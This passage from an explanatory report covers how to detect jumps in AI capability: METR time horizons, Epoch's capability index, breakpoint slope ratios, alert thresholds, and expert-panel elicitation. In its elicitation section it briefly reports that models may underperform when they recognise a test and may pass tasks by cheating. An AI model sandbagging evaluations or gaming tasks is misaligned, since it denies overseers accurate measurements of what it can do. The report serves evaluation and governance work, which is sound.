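Most of these results lie inside the published 95% range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's note, the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. For a warning system, the main problem is that these choices generally have the most effect on the newest model's estimate, which is used to judge whether a jump has happened. Estimates for the older models that set the trend barely change. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains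 that METR needs tasks a model can't do to place an upper limit on its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

One easy safeguard is to compare the 50% and 80% time horizons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability, but on it or slightly below at 80%. A rule that required both horizons to be above trend would not have flagged the model.

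Adding harder tasks helps only for a while. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. An evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't cover every model. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no estimate.

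Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's internal data support part of this. In October, its agents succeeded on just under half of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight, so their 50% horizon on that work was a few hours at most, not a week. The lower level alone would not spoil a screen, because a screen looks for changes. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, a jump in METR's measure will exaggerate the change in practical ability.

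### How a capability index works

A capability index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI's index uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. Its central formula gives the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b shows how sharply scores rise with capability, which depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The formula comes from item response theory, which testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

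The formula can be used to estimate missing benchmark results. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1.5, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2. A new model scores 88% on the easy benchmark but hasn't been tested on the hard one. That score corresponds to a capability of 2.5, from which the formula predicts 27% on the hard benchmark. The monitor can then compare this model with one that was tested only on the hard benchmark.

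Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values, and leaves out combinations with no result. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link the other results together, so the team excluded any model with fewer than four scores. A new model therefore can't enter the index until it has that many.

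The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set it by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Ignoring missing scores is harmless only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to the result. A developer that publishes its best scores and withholds the others will make its models look more capable than they are. Estimates are also less precise for models with few scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, uses a similar index and pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models released in the same month. That is sensible for a price index, but here it could hide a jump in capability by a new model with few scores.

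The index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and that each gain of about 0.19 units corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. If both indicators rise, a monitor should count that as little more than one signal.

### Why saturation hides progress

Benchmarks saturate quickly. Anthropic reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, to saturating it in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

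Under the index formula, a gain of one percentage point on a test represents more progress near the top of the scale than in the middle. With a slope of 2, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.02 units of capability, or about two weeks of progress at 0.55 units a year. A rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.35 units, or nearly eight months. At that level, one wrong entry in the answer key of a 100-question test could hide more than half a year of progress.

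A saturated benchmark does limited damage to an index as long as harder benchmarks still separate the leading models. The monitor has to add these before the older benchmark saturates, so that enough models are tested on both. When nearly every model fails a very new benchmark, the scores provide little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

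### Fitting two lines and taking the slope ratio

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the scores of frontier models over time, one before a breakpoint and one after it. The method also estimates where the breakpoint falls. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no change and a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast after the breakpoint.

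Suppose the monitor in the running example records the best new model in each of eight quarters, with index scores of 120, 122, 124, 126, 128, 130, 133 and 137. The frontier gains 2 points a quarter at first, then 3, then 4. For each of four possible breakpoints, the table shows the best-fitting pair of lines that meet at that point.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio | Sum of squared errors |
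|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| Quarter 5 | 1.89 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Quarter 6 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Quarter 7 | 2.11 | 4.54 | 2.15 | 0.54 |

If the rule raises a flag at a ratio of 2, the level Ho and colleagues used, the best fit in the table gives no flag. Moving the breakpoint by one quarter gives a flag, and the errors remain small either way. The later slope then depends on a single new model, the only point beyond the breakpoint.

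Measurement error matters just as much. Suppose the last model's true score is 137 but is measured as 139 or 135, an error well within the range that Epoch AI gave for o1-mini. With the breakpoint still at quarter 6, the ratio is 2.27 for the higher score and 1.26 for the lower. If the method can choose a new breakpoint, the higher score moves the breakpoint to quarter 7 and the ratio reaches 3.1.

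On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold. The breakpoint falls several months before the first reasoning models, which probably caused most of the change. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden step upwards, and a step may pull the breakpoint to an earlier date. When Epoch AI later tested for acceleration, it compared seven shapes of trend, including one that allows a step when reasoning models arrive. Its two-line version adds a breakpoint only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra complexity. A monitor should adopt a similar rule before seeing the scores, because someone who chooses the breakpoint afterwards can often get the answer they want.

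### Errors that better fitting can't remove

Contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data, raises scores without a matching gain in ability and can cause a false alarm. Comparing results on public and private tasks is a useful check, but the result can be ambiguous. Opus 4.6's horizon was much lower on private tasks, but almost all of the difference came from a few public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of task.

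The screen can miss a capability if elicitation is weak, meaning that the prompts, tools or budget fail to bring out the model's full ability. METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its set-up on a few practice tasks before the main test. It then checks whether the model had enough computing budget and whether it passed any tasks by cheating. The Frontier Model Forum's report adds that testers should distinguish a model that can't answer from one that refuses to. Models may also score below their ability when they recognise a test. Better elicitation can cause a false alarm if the monitor uses it only on new models. Retesting an older model with the new set-up would show how much of the gain came from the set-up.

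The choice of benchmarks can shift the index. Ho and colleagues think their index leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Claude models did better than it predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a monitor could change Claude's position by adding more benchmarks of either kind. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A company's own index carries a further risk, because the company may train its models with its internal tests in mind. Anthropic's version uses mostly internal benchmarks, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

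A deeper objection is that stretching one part of the capability scale changes the slope ratio. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. If a time horizon doubles every four months, for example, progress measured in doublings is steady and the ratio is 1. Measured in hours, the gain in the second year is eight times the gain in the first.

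Given Lewis's objection, a ratio of 2 does not prove that AI is becoming "twice as capable" per year. A screen can still work without equal units if it uses the same scale throughout and treats a flag as a reason to investigate. After a flag, the monitor should check which benchmarks produced the acceleration and whether it also appears on another reasonable scale.

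## Setting the level at which the screen raises a flag

Ho and colleagues looked for a slope ratio of 2, but a monitor could instead raise a flag at 1.5 or 1.25. A lower level produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so choosing a level means deciding which error is worse.

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a system that tracks several indicators and treats a value beyond a threshold as a warning of a currency crisis within 24 months. They chose the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises.

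### The noise-to-signal ratio

Kaminsky and Reinhart's work made a simple measure of this balance popular:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / hit rate

For a capability screen, the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet quarters (those without a jump) in which the screen raises a flag. The hit rate is the share of jumps it catches. The ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate is 1 for a screen that raises flags at random, and a lower ratio is better.

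Suppose the monitor in the running example can choose between four levels, with these invented error rates:

| Slope ratio that raises a flag | Jumps caught | False alarms in quiet quarters | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 95% | 30% | 0.316 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| 1.75 | 60% | 4% | 0.067 |
| 2 | 40% | 1% | 0.025 |

The strictest level has by far the best ratio but misses 60% of jumps. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) point out in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that thresholds chosen by this ratio can miss a high share of crises when crises are rare. The ratio does not account for how much people want to avoid a miss.

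### Putting a weight on misses

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, added that information. They tested 89 indicators on data from 18 wealthy countries and ranked them by a weighted loss:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the decision-maker minds misses more. Alessi and Detken also compared each indicator with the option of ignoring it. Ignoring it means either never raising a flag, which gives a loss of θ, or always raising one, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if its loss is below the smaller of these two losses.

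| Weight on misses (θ) | Best of the four levels | Loss at that level | Loss without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.112 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.063 | 0.05 |

The best level falls from 2 to 1.25 as the weight on misses rises, even though the data are the same in every row. At a weight of 0.95 the screen is useless, because treating every quarter as if a jump had occurred would do better.

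The IMF's older emerging-market model minimised the combined percentages of missed crises and false alarms, which amounts to a weight of 0.5 on missed crises. Alessi and Detken thought a weight below 0.5 more realistic for central bankers. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, whereas one that acts on a false alarm faces public anger for ending the boom. Even acting on a correct warning may bring criticism, since nobody can observe the crisis that was averted.

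The last two reasons also apply to AI developers, but they only explain why someone might prefer to miss a jump and don't give society a reason to prefer it. The first applies less well because, although a developer can restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### What a flag means when jumps are rare

With a flag level of 1.5, the screen catches 80% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters. Most of its flags are still false alarms, because jumps are rare. In 100 quarters of the running example, the screen catches on average 4 of the 5 jumps and gives 9.5 false alarms in the 95 quiet quarters, so only 4 of the 13.5 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

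The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often jumps occur:

| Chance of a jump per quarter | Correct flags in 100 quarters | False alarms in 100 quarters | Chance of a jump after a flag | Chance of a jump without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 67% | 5.3% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 8, so they become 8 to 19, or a chance of about 30%. That multiplier is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio, so the ratio is a good measure of how much a flag should change anyone's mind, although it is a poor guide to where to set the level.

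A flag from a second screen with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 8 again and raise the probability to 77%, if the two screens' errors were independent. A capability index and a time horizon overlap too much for their errors to be independent, so flags from both would justify a smaller increase.

A 30% chance of a jump is six times the normal level and well worth investigating, but reviewers will find nothing behind most flags and may start to expect this. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. Evaluators, often under a tight deadline, dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

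### How many false alarms is one miss worth?

The weight θ applies to error rates, not to individual errors. At a 5% base rate, there are 19 quiet quarters for every quarter with a jump, so a weight of 0.5, which may look neutral, makes one miss count as much as 19 false alarms. At a 1% base rate, the same weight makes one miss count as much as 99 false alarms.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz mainly use a loss that weights individual errors and takes the base rate into account. Suppose a monitor decides that one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms. With that weighting fixed, the best of the four levels is 2 at a base rate of 1%, 1.5 at 5%, and 1.25 at 20%.

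Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that including the base rate in the loss function makes the result sensitive to small changes in the weight and the function hard to use for policy. The result is indeed sensitive. At a 5% base rate, raising the weight on an individual miss from 0.95 to 0.99 has the same effect as raising θ from 0.5 to 0.84. But that change also makes one miss as bad as 99 false alarms instead of 19, so a large effect is reasonable. Asking decision-makers how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, instead of asking for a weight, avoids most of the confusion. Since nobody knows the base rate for AI, they should see the flag level their answer implies at several possible base rates.

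If a screen produces the probability of a jump instead of a slope ratio, and one miss is as bad as *n* false alarms, the monitor should raise a flag once that probability exceeds 1/(*n* + 1). This threshold is 20% when *n* is 4 and about 9% when *n* is 10.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend fixing the threshold in this way before looking at any data. The more common practice is to search past data for the threshold that would have worked best, and to repeat the search whenever new data arrive. This partly fits the threshold to noise. In their simulations, thresholds fixed in advance performed better on average on new data, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Regardless of those results, a fixed threshold also ensures that a new flag reflects a change in the evidence rather than in the threshold.

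### Why the alert threshold is below the critical one

A slope ratio measures how fast capabilities are growing, but a monitor also needs to know how close a particular model is to a critical threshold. A flag set at the threshold itself would come too late, because models improve between tests and scores contain errors.

The second problem has arisen in tests for biological risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so outsiders could not tell whether Opus 4.5 was really below the threshold, or even whether it helped more than Opus 4.

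The alert threshold should therefore be lower than the critical one by a buffer:

buffer = expected progress between evaluations + measurement error

Suppose models gain 15 index points a year, the developer tests every three months, and a score may be wrong by 2 points. Expected progress between tests is 3.75 points, so the buffer is 3.75 + 2 = 5.75 points. If the critical threshold is 160, the alert threshold is 154.25. A model that scores just under 154.25 might have a true level of about 156.25, and three months of normal progress would bring it to about 160 by the next test.

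If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the buffer grows to 9.5 points and the alert threshold drops to 150.5. The developer could keep the buffer at 5.75 by testing twice as often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google DeepMind, which uses alert thresholds of this kind, for not explaining what its safety buffer is. It also argues for frequent tests on a regular schedule, because a developer that waits until it notices a jump may have too little time to prepare.

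The formula covers the time until the next test but not the time needed to respond. If new safeguards take two months to build, a developer whose models gain 15 points a year needs a buffer 2.5 points larger. The formula also allows only for expected progress, so the buffer can be too small for a jump. Before o1-mini, progress was about 6 points a year. With quarterly tests and an error of 2 points, the formula would have given a buffer of 3.5 points, little more than half of that model's 6.6-point gain. A developer that wants protection against jumps has to base the buffer on the largest gain it considers plausible and accept more false alarms.

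Imperfect tests are another reason for an early alert. Bova and colleagues model a series of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. An AI system may fail a test despite having the ability, so each test above the threshold is another chance to notice that the system has crossed it. In one of their scenarios, severity runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and testers have few good tests above level 6. The chance of never detecting the crossing is then about 40%. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 4 reduces that chance to about 25%, while placing it in the poorly tested range raises the chance above 80%.

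### The early warning protocol in METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers behind the frontier can adapt. It saves them the cost of full dangerous-capability tests while their models are clearly too weak to need them. A developer may rely on cheap benchmarks as long as its models meet three conditions:

- They score below a "general capability threshold" on every listed benchmark of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with the limits set conservatively below the best results of early 2024.
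- They score below "pre-hazard thresholds" on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, set well below the results of human experts and leading models.
- The developer has not trained them specially on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, stricter measures begin at once, including the early warning protocol. The developer tests for each hazardous capability unless it already has strong reason to think the model lacks it. Before training a leading model further, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside body must approve it. If the model has a hazardous capability, or the developer can't produce reasonably strong evidence that it doesn't, the developer adds the safeguards and pauses development and deployment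 as needed until they are ready.

The developer repeats the full evaluation whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated. It also runs the evaluation at least every six months, because techniques applied after the main training can improve a model.

Developers using the template publish two scores for each hazard. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the score the developer would expect from a model that has it. If these were, for example, 50% and 70%, a model that scored 60% would probably not be dangerous, but nobody could rule it out. Between the two scores, the protocol puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate if misses are given a high weight.

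METR's template sets out the procedure but leaves the threshold scores blank. Its reference scores come from 2024 models, and a developer using it today would have to choose newer tests. METR also warns that the stricter measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

### Watch, review and act

A single flag level discards information about how strong the evidence is. In the running example, slope ratios of 1.55 and 2.4 raise the same flag, although the higher ratio is much stronger evidence of a jump. It also makes sense to retest a model on weaker evidence than would justify delaying its release, because retesting is a small burden and a delay may be a large one.

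Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, and a false alarm does 2 units if the monitor only watches more closely, 10 if it calls a review, and 50 if the developer adds safeguards or delays a release. The rule for probability thresholds then gives a different break-even probability for each response.

| Level | Slope ratio | Response | Break-even chance of a jump | Chance of a jump in this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
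| Watch | 1.25 to 1.5 | Retest the model and test more often | 2% | 4% |
| Review | 1.5 to 2 | Run harder tests and consult the panel | 9% | 19% |
| Act | 2 or more | Add safeguards or delay release | 33% | 68% |

The last column uses the screen's invented error rates and a 5% base rate. Out of every 100 quarters, the monitor would watch in about 20, review in about 11 and act in 3. The break-even points are calculated as if every response prevented all the harm from a miss. Watching and reviewing help only if they lead to action, so their true break-even points are somewhat higher.

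The top level should require more than one number. In the eight-quarter example, an error of 2 points in the last score moved the slope ratio between 1.26 and 2.27, enough to change the response from watching to acting. If the base rate is 1%, the probability of a jump given a ratio of 2 or more is only 29%, which is too low to justify action. A monitor could reasonably require a repeated test and support from a different kind of evidence before moving to the top level.

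Some proposals set that level much higher. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a common threshold of five times the baseline rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, would have fallen well short. Such a threshold would give few false alarms, but its users would also need lower thresholds to get any early warning.

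Experts broadly support having several kinds of threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes (+1.13). They supported thresholds based on capabilities, on the probability and severity of harm, and on "red lines" that no safeguard makes acceptable, but only weakly supported thresholds based on training compute (+0.28). They also supported several tiers of capability threshold (+0.90), but were unsure how many tiers of risk threshold there should be.

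The survey also supports a review stage before action. Respondents strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (+1.49). Their average response was exactly 0 on whether exceeding the threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable.

### Who should decide what a miss is worth

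Statisticians can estimate how many misses and false alarms each level would produce, but how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss is a value judgment. Sarlin and von Schweinitz assign that judgment to the policymaker, who should make it in advance.

Estimates of harm can inform the answer but not settle it. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm from misuse as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. They note that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a needless delay costs a developer $50 million. If every missed jump caused $1 billion in damage, a miss would cost as much as 20 false alarms, and the developer should act when the probability of a jump reaches about 5%. If only one missed jump in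 ten caused that much damage, a miss would cost as much as 2 false alarms on average, and the threshold would be 33%. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a quantitative threshold, since there are almost no past cases to check the estimates against.

Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. A developer that sets its own threshold will therefore probably give too little weight to misses, even if its staff are honest. Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker triggers, the others come under pressure to match them. They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter.

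The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed had similar concerns. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had an average score of +1.54, the second highest in the survey.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
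| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The survey's respondents were already interested in the subject and were not asked directly whether thresholds are a good tool. Some also worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection is stronger for choosing benchmarks than for choosing the weight, because a broad panel doesn't need to understand slope ratios to say how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one missed jump. Technical staff can turn the answer into a flag level. Publishing the answer and the level before the next results arrive would make it harder to change the level to suit a particular model.

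## Running the expert panel on low-probability risks

A screen with known error rates gives a rough probability that capabilities have jumped, but it doesn't estimate how likely the jump is to lead to serious harm. Such harm is too rare for past cases to provide an estimate, so a monitor has to ask experts for a probability that it can compare with a break-even point.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

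In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives a probability with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons for outlying estimates, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds until they converge. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful member from dominating. The drawback is that a three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). At its recent pace, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 4 points in that time.

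The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) needs only two private estimates from each expert, with a discussion between them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines their second estimates mathematically.

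Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't require experts to discuss the questions with each other. They first answer test questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on the test get more weight on the panel's actual questions.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries | One facilitated discussion | None needed |
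| Treatment of disagreement | Further rounds to reduce it | Left in place after discussion | Left in place |
| Weights | Equal | Equal, or based on test questions | Based on test questions |
| Main cost | Months of rounds | Getting everyone to a meeting | Writing good test questions |

IDEA is probably the most practical of these for a quarterly monitor, since it takes one meeting and doesn't press people to agree. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, already uses it to estimate risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

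### Choosing members and writing questions

The people who know a model best usually work for its developer. Anthropic's staff surveys, for example, draw on well-informed people with a stake in the answer. One compromise is to let company staff present evidence and answer questions but not give estimates. Other panel members should declare jobs, shares, research funding and any early access to models. If the monitor records these interests beside each estimate, a reader can recalculate the result without the members who have them.

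A panel can be small. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine cybersecurity experts. In a review for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Baret, Révai and colleagues conclude that small groups give similar combined results to large ones. It makes sense to include both specialists and generalist forecasters because neither group has been consistently more accurate about AI.

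Each question needs a deadline and a test that settles it. "Is this model dangerous?" has neither. A panel reviewing a flag could instead answer two linked questions:

- Will a repeat test on private tasks, finished by 31 March, still give a slope ratio of at least 1.5?
- If it does, what is the chance that within a year someone uses the model in a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage?

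The monitor can score the experts on the first question because its answer will be known within the quarter. The second question matters more, but the monitor will probably never be able to score the experts usefully on it.

Small flaws in a question's wording can change what an answer means. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risk with language models in place of the experts, and the models' estimates differed systematically from the human ones. They traced the difference to an ambiguity about which conditions to assume, and clearer wording produced consistent estimates.

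The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An early question asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecast that 25% of members will choose "rapid" is not the same as a 25% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the confusion, the institute revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

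Questions about the near future should also be ones the experts disagree on, because a result that both sides expect can't show which side is right. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated threats to humanity. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that the two groups often agreed about short-term events but disagreed strongly about the long-term risks those events were supposed to predict.

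### Two rounds of private estimates

In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces some of the biases that appear when organisers ask for a fixed range, such as a 90% range.

One ransomware model in the cybersecurity study had ten risk factors, and the experts had to estimate each one for five levels of AI capability, so each person faced 50 sets of estimates and reasons. The team reduced this number by skipping factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. A quarterly panel will have to be much more selective about what it asks experts to estimate.

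After the first round, the facilitator shares the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them. The experts should make their second private estimates before the meeting ends. In the OECD project, computer scientists rated AI capabilities in a survey, then discussed the results online for three hours. Many described during the meeting how they would change their ratings, but Baret and colleagues found that nobody went back to the survey to change them.

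Experts often still disagree after discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. New data may do more to narrow disagreement. In a later study of biological risk, estimates moved noticeably closer after participants saw the results of an experiment and one another's forecasts.

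Language models could make parts of this process faster. Lorenz and Fritz had five simulated experts predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. With the two leading models they tested, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent whose scores the simulated panel had been given, which is what a capability jump would look like. For now, simulated panels are better suited to finding ambiguous questions before the human experts meet than to replacing the experts.

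### Asking about probabilities below 1%

On a scale of whole percentages, an expert who thinks an event has a 1-in-10,000 chance must choose between 0%, which rules the event out, and 1%, which is 100 times too high. A panel on low-probability risks needs a scale that goes down in factors of ten, for instance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million.

The way a question is asked can change the answers enormously. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents from the same group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. It's also unclear which answer was closer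 to the truth. Tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, might have been less affected, but nobody had tested them.

According to Morris, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight once asked to think about it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* adds that people avoid answers close to 0 or 1, and that averages of their answers can show the same tendency. Morris suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. A facilitator could ask each expert for the same probability as a number and as a comparison, and return inconsistent answers to the expert before the discussion.

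Standard calculations can also fail near zero. To compare experts, IDEA facilitators commonly stretch every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 0.2% and 5%. Stretching this range to 90% confidence multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 1.5, which puts the lower bound at −0.2%, an impossible probability. Applying the same stretch on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 0.09% to 11%.

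Splitting an event into conditional steps turns one very small probability into several that are easier to judge. Consider these invented estimates for one route to a biological attack within a year:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| A novice seriously attempts an attack with a model's help | 10% |
| The model gives useful instructions despite its safeguards | 20% |
| The novice produces the pathogen | 5% |
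| Its release causes a large outbreak | 10% |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The experts must estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. A novice who has reached the third step is probably more capable than the average novice, so the average novice's success rate would be too low an estimate for that step. Errors also multiply, so if every estimate is half the true value, the product is one-sixteenth of the true probability.

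SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. Experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage, so uncertainty about one step carries through to the result.

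A single chain can leave out other routes to the same harm. Murray and colleagues describe fault trees, which start from the failure and work backwards to every combination of causes that could produce it. In the biological example, the panel would assume the outbreak had occurred and ask how it happened. The novice might have recruited a skilled accomplice, or used a downloaded model without safeguards. The panel has to add the probabilities of these routes, allowing for overlap, so the total is higher than the 0.01% for the first route. People who did not design the screen may notice more routes, an advantage the IMF sought with its Tail Risk Group.

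### Weighting experts by calibration and information

Cooke's model gives more weight to experts whose stated uncertainty has proved realistic. For each test question, an expert usually gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% in the highest.

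The calibration score measures how well the actual shares, *s*, fit the expected shares, *p*. With *N* questions, the calculation is:

*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

calibration = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2*ND*

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected pattern this badly or worse by chance. An information score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with a broad background distribution. An expert who gives very wide ranges may be well calibrated but provides little information.

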